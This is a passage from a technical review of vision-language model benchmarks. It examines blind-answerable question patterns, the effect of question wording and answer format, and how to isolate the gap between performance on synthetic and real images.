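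Step 5 estimates what the model learned from the patterns in the test. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For questions with a numerical answer, it is mean relative accuracy, which *ReTAC* (2026) defines as the share of ten error limits (5%, 10% and so on up to 50%) that an answer meets. If a sofa is 200 cm long and the model says 244 cm, the error is 22%. The answer meets the six limits from 25% to 50%, so it scores 0.6.

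| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench asks about distances, sizes and layouts in indoor rooms. *Reason, Then Re-reason* (2026) describes it as more than 5,000 questions about 288 real videos. CV-Bench asks spatial and counting questions about photographs. Both use question templates and contain patterns that a model can learn in minutes. For VSI-Bench, the whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor.

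MMMU, the test of university subjects, has no templates, and the model learned almost nothing from it. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by drawing on knowledge of the subjects. Fine-tuning on other questions would not add to that knowledge.

MMStar is the most useful comparison. Its designers removed questions that language models could answer without the image. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the two looked alike on an ordinary blind test. Fine-tuning raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) also suggests that MMStar's filter worked fairly well. Three VLMs were exactly as accurate without the image as with it on 20.2% of the questions, compared with the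 17.0% that coincidence alone would produce.

The size of the gain depends on the set-up. On CV-Bench, it ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs. A small gain does not prove that a test is free of exploitable patterns, because a stronger model might find some that Qwen2-7B missed.

### Why questions about real rooms are predictable

CLEVR's program picks the colours in its scenes at random, so knowing that an object is a cube does not help anyone guess its colour. VSI-Bench also uses programs to compute the answers to its template questions, but they work from 3D scans of real rooms and cannot choose the furniture, so the answers are not automatically balanced in the same way.

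Brown and colleagues found that "2" is the answer to over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions. In CV-Bench's depth questions, which ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are never right in the 42 that mention them. The size questions in VSI-Bench are especially easy to guess. They all ask for an object's longest dimension in the same words, changing only the object's name. Dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a guess of 90 cm will usually be very close. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so their name helps much less. A simple statistical model with no images, which relied almost entirely on the average size for each kind of object, scored 61.4% on these questions, compared with 29.9% for a baseline based on answer frequency.

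Templates make such patterns easier to learn, because hundreds of questions differ only in the one word that predicts the answer. A language model may also have already learned some of these patterns from text about dishwashers.

The patterns come from how the questions are made, so a model can learn them without training on the test itself. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to write 10,000 new questions about other rooms, and fine-tuned the VLM LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Someone who saw only the first number would probably conclude the model had become much better at judging space.

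*Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) raises the same concern about published models. SpaceR-7B and VILASR-7B gained 14.2 and 12.7 points on VSI-Bench, but their scores on three other spatial tests fell by as much as 7.7 points. The paper attributes this to training data that closely resembled VSI-Bench.

### Removing the guessable questions

To reduce the problem, Brown and colleagues wrote filters by hand for each question type in VSI-Bench. The filters use only statistics about the answers. For example, they remove size questions where the object is close to the average size for its kind. The result, VSI-Bench-Debiased, keeps 2,362 of the original 5,130 questions. The table shows how LLaVA-Video-7B did on both versions, before and after training on the 10,000 questions.

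| | Original: with video | Original: blind | Difference | Debiased: with video | Debiased: blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

After training, the model scored 12.4 points higher with the video than without it on the original test, and 16.7 points higher on the debiased one. Removing more than half of any test might change the scores, so Brown and colleagues also deleted 54% of the questions at random, ten times. The video still raised the score by 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The larger gain on the debiased test therefore depends on which questions the filters removed.

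The effect varies by model. Among seven models, the benefit of seeing the video grew most after filtering for the two with the highest blind scores, this one and Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning in video, whose benefit rose from 19.2 to 26.0 points. The benefit barely changed for models that had not learned the shortcuts. An automated filter that repeatedly removes the questions a blind model answers most easily helped less than the handwritten filters. On MMMU, where the stress-test had found little to remove, the automated filter had no more effect than random deletion.

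Filtering removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the filtered and original versions test different mixes of skills. The filters may also introduce a new bias. If they remove most beds of ordinary length, the remaining beds are unusual, and a model that sensibly expects ordinary beds is at a disadvantage. This resembles the unfairness that Hudson and Manning objected to in re-split datasets. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress-test on the filtered version, so their work does not show how much a model could still learn from it.

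Other researchers now use the debiased version to defend their results. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that a model's score fell only from 62.7 to 56.4 between the original and debiased tests, and presents this as evidence of real spatial ability. A fall of 6.3 points is hard to interpret alone, because LLaVA-Video-7B fell 5.4 points before it was trained on VSI-style questions and 8.4 points after. The first model's blind scores on both versions would be better evidence. *SpatialDuet* (2026) uses the debiased questions to check its own gains in a similar way.

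### Images that contradict the question

All these methods try to make the answer unpredictable. A test can also make the question suggest a wrong answer, so that guessing from the text gives the wrong answer. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, ViLP, which has 300 questions, each with three images and three answers. The text suggests one of the answers, and the other two are unlikely unless one sees the image. For example, a question about which animal shown has the longest neck suggests "giraffe", but the correct answer for another image might be "elephant" or "camel".

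Luo and colleagues describe their requirements with conditional probabilities. For a question Q and an image I that contradicts expectations:

- P(expected answer | Q) is high, so the text alone points to the expected answer.
- P(correct answer | Q, I) is high, so the image makes the correct answer clear.
- P(correct answer | Q) and P(expected answer | Q, I) are both low, so the correct answer is a poor guess without the image and the expected answer is clearly wrong with it.

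Few photographs meet these conditions, so Luo and colleagues generated images with text-to-image models, mainly DALL·E 3 and Flux. The team sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to get one that matched the question and the unlikely answer, and people checked the results. Each question also starts with a statement that leads towards the expected answer. The model being tested has to reply with a single word of its own, so it can't rule out the obvious option and pick from the rest.

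| | Unlikely answers | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text only | 0.0% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o, with images | 66.2% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with images | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| People | 98.3% | 99.7% |

The test was designed to produce a text-only score of zero. Guessing still scores 12.5% on CLEVR's balanced colour questions, but here every correct answer must come from the image. GPT-4o got 91.0% of the expected answers right with the images and 92.3% without them, so its score on those answers does not show that it used the images.

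GPT-4o's wrong answers are harder to interpret. A model may recognise a strange object and still give the usual answer, or it may fail to recognise the object. People scored 98.3%, so the images are clear enough for humans, but there are no matching photographs of the strange objects to compare the images with. Luo and colleagues also made some more realistic images with a newer generator and found that these could be harder for models.

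Unexpectedly, removing the leading statement lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the unlikely answers from 66.2% to 56.0%, possibly because the statement had made clear which feature the question was about. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B, a weaker model, rose from 35.3% to 41.5%. The images and correct answers were the same in both versions.

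## How is the wording of questions controlled?

Two tests can have equally well balanced answers and still differ in how they phrase their questions, as VQA v2's human questions about photographs and CLEVR's templated ones about renders do. Separating the effect of the wording from that of the images takes a third score, for templated questions about photographs:

gap = (photographs with human wording − photographs with templates) + (photographs with templates − renders with templates)

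The gap between scores on real and synthetic images can be split into the effect of the wording and the effect of the images. Suppose a model scores 80% on photographs with questions written by people and 60% on renders with templated questions, a gap of 20 points. If it scores 65% on photographs with templated questions, the wording accounts for 15 of those points and the images for five.

### Sentences from templates

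For each of CLEVR's question families, Johnson and colleagues wrote one or two templates by hand and had crowd workers reword them. They also gave the generator synonyms for shapes, colours and materials, so one program can produce "How many rubber cubes are there?" or "How many matte blocks are there?" CLEVR still has only about 360 templates, each of which produced close to 2,800 questions on average.

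GQA has 524 patterns. Hudson and Manning wrote 250 of them and took the other 274 from questions that people had asked in VQA v1, by replacing some of the words with slots. "What color is the apple?" became "What TYPE is the OBJECT?" Many patterns also contain alternative words and optional phrases, which the generator chooses at random. One pattern allows "what" or "which" at the start and an optional "do you think" in the middle, so a program that finds the apple and returns its colour can produce four sentences:

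- What color is the apple?
- Which color is the apple?
- What color do you think is the apple?
- Which color do you think is the apple?

The last two are slightly odd English, and all four keep the same word order. GQA gets more variety from the object slot, which can hold a longer description such as "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator". The longer description also changes the program, because the model now has to find the refrigerator first.

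### What templates leave out

CLEVR-Humans tests whether a system trained on questions built from templates can handle questions from people. Johnson and colleagues showed crowd workers CLEVR images and some of CLEVR's own questions, and asked them to write new ones that would be "hard for a smart robot to answer". Each new question had to have an answer that CLEVR already used. Three other workers answered each question, and the team dropped the questions that most of these workers got wrong. This left 17,817 questions for training, 7,202 for validation and 7,145 for testing.

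Both tests use the same kind of rendered images, so the source of the images can't explain a difference in score. The table gives the accuracy of four systems from 2017 after training on CLEVR's templated questions, and again after further training on the questions written by people.

| | CLEVR's own questions | Human questions, before fine-tuning | Human questions, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
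| Blind network | 47.0% | 27.5% | 36.5% |
| Simple network with images | 54.3% | 37.7% | 43.2% |
| Network with attention | 73.2% | 50.4% | 57.6% |
| Model that writes programs | 95.4% | 54.0% | 66.6% |

The best system lost 41 points of accuracy when people wrote the questions. One part of the system translates a question into a program, and another runs the program on the image. Johnson and colleagues fine-tuned only the translating part, so the 12.6 points the system regained came from interpreting the questions better, not from processing the images better. For instance, it learned to treat the new word "box" as "cube".

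Differences in phrasing do not explain the whole loss. The workers were trying to write difficult questions, and some needed operations that CLEVR's programs lack, such as finding the object with a unique shape. People also used "left" and "right" differently from CLEVR's geometric definitions. *FiLM* (2017) describes a similar pattern in another system. After fine-tuning, that system could answer questions about reflections and hidden objects but still struggled with hypothetical ones. The blind network's nine-point gain is a further complication, because it means human questions have their own predictable answers.

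### People write differently about drawings and photographs

Hiring people to write all the questions does not make the language the same either. The same group built NLVR, which uses drawings, and later NLVR2, which sets the same true-or-false task with photographs.

*A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning* (Suhr, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) describes NLVR, a dataset that uses program-generated pictures of three boxes holding triangles, squares and circles in three colours. Each writer saw four pictures and wrote one sentence that was true of two of them and false of the others. The program had made two of the pictures by reshuffling the objects in the other two, so a sentence that only said an object was present would rarely work. The dataset has 3,962 different sentences and 92,244 sentence-image pairs.

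The researchers also tested a classifier that received an exact list of the objects in place of the picture. It scored 67.7% on the public test set, compared with 66.1% for the best system that used the pictures and 56.2% for always answering "true". The classifier and the picture-based system differ in other ways, but perfect information about the image did not solve the task. The classifier had scored 99.99% on its training sentences, so the difficulty was in generalizing to new ones.

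*A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes NLVR2, which uses pairs of similar web photographs. A writer saw four pairs, chose two and wrote a sentence that was true of those two but not of the others, so every sentence appears with both answers. A network given no images did no better than always answering "true" (51.1%). People scored about 96%, and the best system at the time scored 54.8%.

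Subtracting the best NLVR score from the best NLVR2 score gives about −11 points, which looks like a synthetic-to-real gap. But NLVR has a vocabulary of 262 words and NLVR2 one of 7,457. The same group also checked samples of sentences from four datasets for particular features of language:

| Share of sentences with | VQA v1 (people, photographs) | GQA (program, photographs) | NLVR (people, drawings) | NLVR2 (people, photographs) |
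|---|---|---|---|---|
| an exact number | 11.5% | 0% | 66% | 41.1% |
| a spatial relation | 42.5% | 43% | 66% | 49% |
| parts joined by words like "and" | 5% | 21.5% | 17% | 33.3% |
| a word like "every" or "each" | 1% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 16.8% |
| a negation | 1% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 9.6% |

NLVR's writers used exact numbers more often than NLVR2's, possibly because NLVR's drawings have so few properties that counting is the easiest way to tell them apart. The writers' task also affects wording. VQA v1 and NLVR2 both pair photographs with text written by people, but negation is about ten times as common in NLVR2, whose writers had to distinguish similar images.

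### When only the phrasing changes

Today's VLMs have seen far more varied language than the systems of 2017, but their scores still depend on phrasing. Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, measured changes to the question and changes to the image on one scale. They gave 22 VLMs multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, then reworded the questions or altered the images without changing the correct answer. Because the datasets offer different numbers of options, the team rescaled each score s using the score r expected from random guessing:

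calibrated score = (s − r) / (1 − r)

This formula applies to scores above chance, where 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score.

| Change | Average calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| Question turned into an instruction | 0.46 |
| Shorter question | 0.45 |
| Wordier question | 0.42 |
| Image blurred | 0.46 |
| Image rotated by 90° | 0.44 |
| Image brightened | 0.39 |

Harmless-looking changes of wording lowered scores by 0.03 to 0.07, and moderate changes to the image lowered them by 0.03 to 0.10. The effects were similar in size, although blurring a photograph is not the same as replacing it with a render.

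Averages over many models hide larger effects on individual ones. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 instructions on ten models and found that accuracy deviated by up to 15%. Some instructions were not neutral (one told the model to act as a careless student), so 15% is too high an estimate for ordinary rephrasing. Accuracy varied far less across repeated runs with the same instruction, with a standard deviation below 0.3 points on MMStar.

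Different models do well with different instructions, which makes it hard to choose one good prompt. With the simplest instruction, GPT-4o scored 53.5% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU test, and the small open model InternVL2.5-1B scored 36.6%, a gap of about 17 points. Averaged over the instructions, excluding the most extreme scores, GPT-4o got 57.8% and InternVL2.5-1B got 33.1%, a gap of about 25 points.

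*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) asks for an object's colour in eight ways. Three models gave the same answer as they did to the plain question about 94% of the time. But InternVL-26B succeeded on only 55–57% of the images when the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe", and on more than 76% with the other phrasings. Wording also affects results on rendered images. On Arnould and colleagues' poker scenes, GPT-4.1-mini's counting accuracy was up to five points higher when the prompt led into a statement of the answer than when it left a blank to fill.

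Some of the highest rates of changed answers come from questions about medical images. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that clinically equivalent rewording changed 19.3% of GPT-5-mini's answers and 22.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. That comparison used the 500 questions on which models had changed their answers most often, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower. Swapping in a synonym changed 6–8% of answers, while rewordings that came close to a negation changed 25–35%. Changed answers don't necessarily change accuracy, because some go from wrong to right.

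### Answer formats and the order of options

A multiple-choice prompt has many details that researchers rarely report. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, varied how the options were labelled (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation after each label and the separator between options. This gave 48 formats with identical content. They also rotated the options so that their order could not affect the result. On V*Bench, a test of finding small details in photographs, the scores ranged as follows:

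| Model | Worst format | Best format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.2% | 61.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.8% | 47.7% |

The smaller Qwen model beat the larger one in seven of the 48 formats. The largest accuracy gap between two formats was nearly 50 points, for an open model on another dataset. Part of the cause is how models split text into tokens. Some split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A", which they are supposed to answer with, never appears in the prompt. Gemma-3 always keeps the letter separate, and its scores varied least.

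The number of options has a larger effect, much of it because guessing succeeds less often when there are more options. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares results on 192 questions with two options and with their original set, where chance is 25%. The accuracy of VLMs that write text fell from 74.9% with two options to 56.5% with the original set. Corrected for chance, the scores are 0.50 and 0.42, a much smaller decline. Models that only score how well a text matches an image fell from 50.6% to 24.1%, no better than guessing in either case. People's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.

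Removing the answer options makes most questions harder. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025), accuracy on the same images was 12 to 28 points lower with open-ended questions, partly because some answers described a plant's condition without using the dataset's name for it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a bigger difference on a task about volume, where offering five options raised accuracy by 39 points on average. But the correct option was always the third one, and Gemma4-31B scored 100% without the images by always choosing it.

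Giving a model answer options can also lead it to answer wrongly. *Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in open-ended form and turned them into yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On GQA, three model families then got more than 15% of them wrong in at least one of the new forms. The relevant object's share of the models' attention also fell, from 19% to 12–13%. However, the 15% leaves out questions that went from wrong to right, and a model that had guessed some of the open-ended answers would get a few of them wrong on any second attempt.

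The evidence on the order of options is mixed. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), shuffling the options changed 40–99% of answers, while rewording the question left most answers unchanged. The shuffled versions also contained new filler options, which one model chose very often, so order was not the only change. Shuffling had little effect in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), which tests models on video. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) finds that reordering the options on BLINK, a test of visual perception, changed the size of the differences between small and large models but did not reverse them. Most of the changed answers about mammograms went from one wrong option to another, which suggests that order matters most when a model is guessing.

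### Fixing the prompt, and what it costs

Changes in wording and answer format are large enough to distort a synthetic-to-real gap. When *Lost in Reality* moved figures onto real screens and paper, models lost 12.4 points on average. Ordinary rewording usually moves a score by less than that, but it could easily hide or double a gap of five points. Changing the answer format can move a score by 12 points or more on the same images. GPT-4o's gap of −42 on the grids of shapes is suspect because the two questions offered different numbers of options.

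The minimum precaution is to use the same prompt, the same options in the same order and the same scoring for both kinds of image. A phrasing that lowers a model's score by five points on both photographs and renders leaves the gap unchanged. But a phrasing may affect the two differently, and a study that uses only one phrasing can't detect this. If the gap is +6 points with one phrasing, +1 with another and −2 with a third, a study that used only the first would report that photographs were easier, even though the direction of the gap is uncertain. It is better to measure the gap separately for several phrasings and report the average and the range. Arnould and colleagues ran all their prompts on renders and on 80 images of real chess scenes, but averaged over the prompts before comparing the two, so their result does not show how much the gap varied between prompts.

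Testing every phrasing on every image source multiplies the number of model calls. Arnould and colleagues paid $0.44 to run one prompt on 210 chess renders, so ten prompts on two sets of that size would cost about $9. Running all 48 formats with four rotations of the options takes 192 calls per question, and Rosenthal and colleagues regard their full procedure as a reference, not as something to do routinely.

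People also have to check that the phrasings mean the same thing and suit both kinds of image. For example, the prompt for the chess renders began by saying that this was not a real chess game, which would be false for a photograph of a real game. Removing that sentence only for the photographs would make the prompts differ, so the wording has to be true of both kinds of image.

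## How can the effect of the image alone be measured?

Benchmarks of photographs and benchmarks of synthetic images usually differ in more than the type of image, even when they use the same prompt. They also differ in subject matter, question difficulty, visual clutter, the size of important details, the reliability of the answer key and the number of answer choices. To measure the effect of the image alone, researchers have to build the two sets of images for that purpose. They can match the concept the images illustrate, the thing they depict, or the pixels themselves.

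### What else differs between two benchmarks

The most obvious difference between GQA's photographs and CLEVR's rendered images is subject matter. A model can do worse on GQA because it has never learned what a colander looks like, even if it handles photographs as well as rendered images.

Two tests of the same skill can also differ in difficulty. On Arnould and colleagues' rendered chess boards, GPT-4.1 was 40 points less accurate at counting large groups of pieces than small ones. If a photographic test mostly shows small groups and a synthetic test mostly shows large ones, this difference alone could make accuracy about 40 points higher on the photographic test. Replacing the photographs with renders of the same small groups would not shrink that gap.

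Clutter also lowers accuracy. *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which an image editor removed similar-looking distractors from pictures and left the rest of each scene alone. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 22.3 points for every method tested. Small details also cause errors. When Fan and colleagues placed figures on paper and screens, Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, lost 19.1 points on figures with text less than 15 pixels high and 8.9 points on figures with text at least 25 pixels high.

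Answer keys differ in quality. If all human errors on GQA came from faulty or ambiguous annotation, a model that made no mistakes would score about 89% on GQA and 100% on a test with a perfect key, a gap of −11 points.

Wording and answer options usually differ between benchmarks as well. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) gives another example of the effect of wording. It compared several versions of its questions about the same images, and the version written directly from the image was the hardest for every model.

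Splitting one benchmark's results by image source does not isolate the effect of the image, because the two groups of pictures also show different things. *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning of Vision-Language Models* mixes collected and generated pictures and compares accuracy on the two within the tasks that contain both. The gap varied in size and sign from model to model, and the paper concludes that flaws in the generated pictures do not explain the benchmark's difficulty. But if the generated pictures happened to have easier content, that could hide an effect of the image source.

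### Matching the concept: Bongard problems in photographs

A Bongard problem, named after its inventor, Mikhail Bongard, has two groups of six pictures, and the solver has to find the rule that separates them. In one problem, every picture on the left shows a single line and every picture on the right shows two. In another, a triangle is above a circle on the left and below it on the right. The original problems are black-and-white drawings.

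Later collections use photographs. Bongard HOI shows people doing things with objects, such as driving a car, and Bongard-OpenWorld covers a wide range of everyday concepts, such as the top of a snow-covered mountain. Models do much better on these collections than on the drawings, which might suggest that photographs are easier. Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, call that comparison "not meaningful" because the collections show different concepts. They built a new set, Bongard-RWR, which expresses the rules of the original drawings in photographs:

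1. GPT-4o described ten ways in which the two sides of a drawn problem might look in real life.
2. A program searched the stock-photo site Pexels and downloaded 15 photographs for each description of each side.
3. GPT-4o kept only the photographs that showed the right rule and were clearly different from the other side.
4. The search stopped once three descriptions had two suitable photographs for each side, which made six per side.

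Running this on the first 100 drawn problems gave 50 photographic ones. The team discarded 14 of these and chose new images by hand for 24 of the remaining 36. They then made another 24 problems by hand, seven of them by building and photographing small scenes, which brought the total to 60.

The table shows how often five open models picked the correct rule from 16 options. The last two columns give accuracy on photographs minus accuracy on the drawings.

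| Model | Drawings | Bongard HOI (photographs, everyday concepts) | Bongard-RWR (photographs, abstract concepts) | Gap with HOI | Gap with RWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 16% | 90% | 25% | +74 | +9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 30% | 93% | 27% | +63 | −3 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 46% | 97% | 32% | +51 | −14 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 70% | 99% | 38% | +29 | −32 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 41% | 96% | 32% | +55 | −9 |

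Photographs look easier than synthetic images by 54 points on average when the concepts are unmatched, but harder by about ten points when the concepts are matched. The large gap therefore came from the concepts. A model can identify "swinging a tennis racket" by recognising the racket, but no single object reveals a rule such as "convex shapes".

The pattern was similar when models had to state the rule in their own words. GPT-4o solved 17% of the drawn problems, 35% of the Bongard HOI problems and 8% of the Bongard-RWR problems, on which people averaged 65%. Małkiński and colleagues conclude that models do badly on the original problems because they are weak at abstract reasoning, not because the pictures are drawings.

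The matched gaps are much less precise than they look in the table. With only 60 problems, a score of 38% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The scores on the drawings also cover 100 problems, at least 40 of which have no photographic counterpart. The comparison is biased if the rules that are hard to photograph are also unusually easy or hard to recognise. With two options instead of 16, two of the five models did better on the photographs and three did worse. The published table also lists InternVL2.5-78B at 0% on the photographs with four options, which is almost certainly an error because it scored 88% with two options and 68% with eight.

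Photographs also bring in colours, backgrounds and odd shapes that the drawings lack. To test their effect, Małkiński and colleagues made variants of the same photographs and asked models to assign two new images to the correct sides. InternVL2-8B solved 16 of the 60 problems with the original photographs and 29 with square crops. Phi-3.5-Vision went from one problem to 16 when the photographs were in greyscale, while Pixtral 12B fell from 26 to 21. Because editing the same photographs changed scores by up to 25 points, some of the −32 for InternVL2.5-78B could be due to layout or colour.

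#### A larger set with generated pictures

The same group later built *Bongard-RWR+*, a set of 5,400 problems (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025). A VLM described each photograph in Bongard-RWR, a language model rewrote each description in 15 ways, and the image generator Flux drew the results. Two reviewers checked every picture and rejected 30.2% of them. The group then combined ten versions of each problem's left side with ten of its right side, which gave 100 new problems for each of 54 originals. They dropped the other six originals because Flux could not draw enough pictures that showed the rule.

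One team compared photographs with generated pictures of the same concepts. They made more photographic problems by using different subsets of two or three photographs per side. Four open models picked the rule from 2, 4, 8 or 16 options. The models' scores on the two kinds of picture differed by 1.25 to 7 points on average, and the generated pictures were slightly easier overall.

Pawlonka and colleagues also report correlations above 0.99 between scores on photographs and on generated pictures. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each is calculated from only four points, one for each number of options. Accuracy falls on both sets as the number of options grows, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed.

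The averages also hide larger differences. With three generated pictures per side and 16 options, InternVL2.5-78B scored 54%. The line that the team fitted to its results implies a score of about 39% on photographs, 15 points lower, while the average difference over the four numbers of options was 7 points. For 40 of the 54 problems, accuracy on the two kinds of picture was within ten points, but for seven it was more than 20 points higher on the generated pictures.

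When the team replaced one of the two pictures on each side with one the reviewers had rejected, accuracy fell by 3.9 to 8.6 points on average, depending on the model. Without the reviewers' check, researchers could find a gap of that size and wrongly attribute it to the look of generated images.

Newer closed models do better on these problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three closed models that Pawlonka and colleagues tested, picked the correct rule from 16 options 82% of the time, compared with 57% for InternVL2.5-78B. They tested the closed models only on the generated pictures, so we can't calculate the gap between synthetic and real images for those models from these results.

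### Matching the content: the same facts in different pictures

Two pictures can illustrate the same concept with different things, such as a tree and a tower for "vertical". A stricter design keeps the thing shown, the question and the answer the same. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this in a test of everyday cultural knowledge about 16 regions. In one question, a model sees a picture of jelly and has to choose the region where it is a common snack for preschool children. The options are Greece, North Korea, Assam and West Java, and the correct answer is West Java.

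The test uses 4,916 images made by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google image generator. To check whether they were a fair substitute for photographs, the team assembled three sets of images for the same 100 facts. One set contained photographs that annotators found on the web, another contained images made by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third contained images made by the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three VLMs answered the questions with each set.

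| Model | Photographs | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gap with 2.5 | Gap with 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83% | 81% | 63% | +2 | +20 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 78% | 76% | 55% | +2 | +23 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68% | 67% | 47% | +1 | +21 |
| Mean | 76.3% | 74.7% | 55.0% | +1.7 | +21.3 |

The models and questions were the same throughout, but the gap was about 20 points larger with the older generator, so most of the +21.3 reflects that generator and not generated images in general. A gap measured with one generator may also be out of date once a better one exists.

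Tan and colleagues conclude that the newer pictures are a valid substitute for photographs. The sample is too small to support that for differences of a few points. In a paired test of n questions, let b be the number that a model gets right only with the photograph, and c the number that it gets right only with the generated picture. Then

gap = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c) / n

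The published table gives only the totals, so b and c are unknown. If Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 11 questions right only with the photograph and 9 right only with the generated picture, the gap would be +2 with a standard error of about 4.5 points. The true gap could then plausibly be anywhere from −7 to +11. Chance is much less likely to explain a gap of 20 points.

Some generated pictures are also wrong. Three annotators checked 500 of the newer ones and rejected 27 (5.4%) by majority vote. One was meant to show the north of Iran as a family destination but showed a family in an unidentifiable forest. Another showed a footballer whose legs disappeared into the ground. If a model could only guess on such pictures, it would score 25% on them instead of about 76%. That would lower its total by almost three points, which is more than the gap of 1.7 points.

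Another problem could instead raise scores on the generated pictures. The prompt for each picture named both the object and the region, and the region is the answer to the question, so the generator may have added typical scenery or decoration that gives the answer away. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures may contain stereotypical cues. Across 12 models, accuracy was 69.8% with a picture and 52.0% when the question named the object in words, so the pictures evidently gave models more information than the name did. Web photographs can also contain regional cues, but not necessarily the same ones. Similar scores on the two sets could therefore hide several effects that cancel out.

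Researchers can match the scene more closely by starting from one image and changing its style. *ENACT* (2025) tests whether models can put shuffled frames or actions from a simulated robot's activities in the right order. To study the effect of realism, *ENACT* used an image generator to redraw the simulator's frames in a realistic style and kept the questions and answers the same. According to the paper, re-creating the scenes one by one in the real world would have cost far too much.

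Redrawing is difficult because objects, lighting and camera position have to stay consistent from frame to frame, and image generators often make mistakes with robot grippers. The prompt therefore contained detailed rules. Even perfectly redrawn frames are still synthetic, so this design measures the effect of a realistic style, not the effect of using a camera.

### Matching the pixels: one figure on many surfaces

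Fan and colleagues' RealForm test places existing figures on pictures of paper, screens and slides without redrawing them. The code blends each figure into the surface by multiplication, so that shadows and stains fall across it, then adds printing and phone-camera effects such as blur. The question, options and answer stay the same, and the model always receives the question as typed text.

The questions come from six existing tests of mathematical and general visual reasoning. The team drew 300 from each and replaced any that a language model answered correctly without the image. They put each figure on three of 15 surfaces (nine kinds of paper, five kinds of screen, and projected slides). Two VLMs then filtered the results, which left 1,580 questions and 4,551 images. The team compares a model's score on each image with its score on the clean figure from the same question.

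| Models | Points lost on the composited images | Points lost on real captures |
|---|---|---|
| 23 open models | 7.6 to 15.0 | 12.4 on average |
| Three strongest closed models | 1.6 to 4.4 | 1.2 to 3.0 |

Even the largest open model, Qwen3.5-397B, lost 10.6 points, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B lost 13.1. A fourth closed model, GPT-6-Luna, lost 14.6. The strongest closed models lost so little that most of the figures must still have been readable, so the open models' losses show a weakness in the models themselves.

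#### The check against real captures

The composited images are synthetic, so the team needed to show that real photographs have the same effect. They took 120 of the questions, 20 from each source test, and photographed every figure on a screen, using three types of screen in all. They also photographed 47 of the figures on folded, crumpled or bent paper. The resulting 167 captures vary in angle and lighting.

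The open models lost an average of 12.4 points on the captures and 11.7 points on the composited images of the same questions and media. The close match suggests the composited images reproduce the average effect of photographing a figure. The match is weaker evidence about individual models or surfaces, because a single capture changes a score by 0.6 points and the captures do not include projected slides.

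#### Why earlier photographed tests gave confusing results

The earlier datasets MathReal, MathScape and MathVision-Wild contain photographs of mathematics problems, but many of these photographs include the printed question as well as the figure. A model then has to read the question from the photograph, whereas with the clean version it may get the question as text. Comparing results on the two versions therefore mixes the effect of photographing the figure with the effect of photographing the question.

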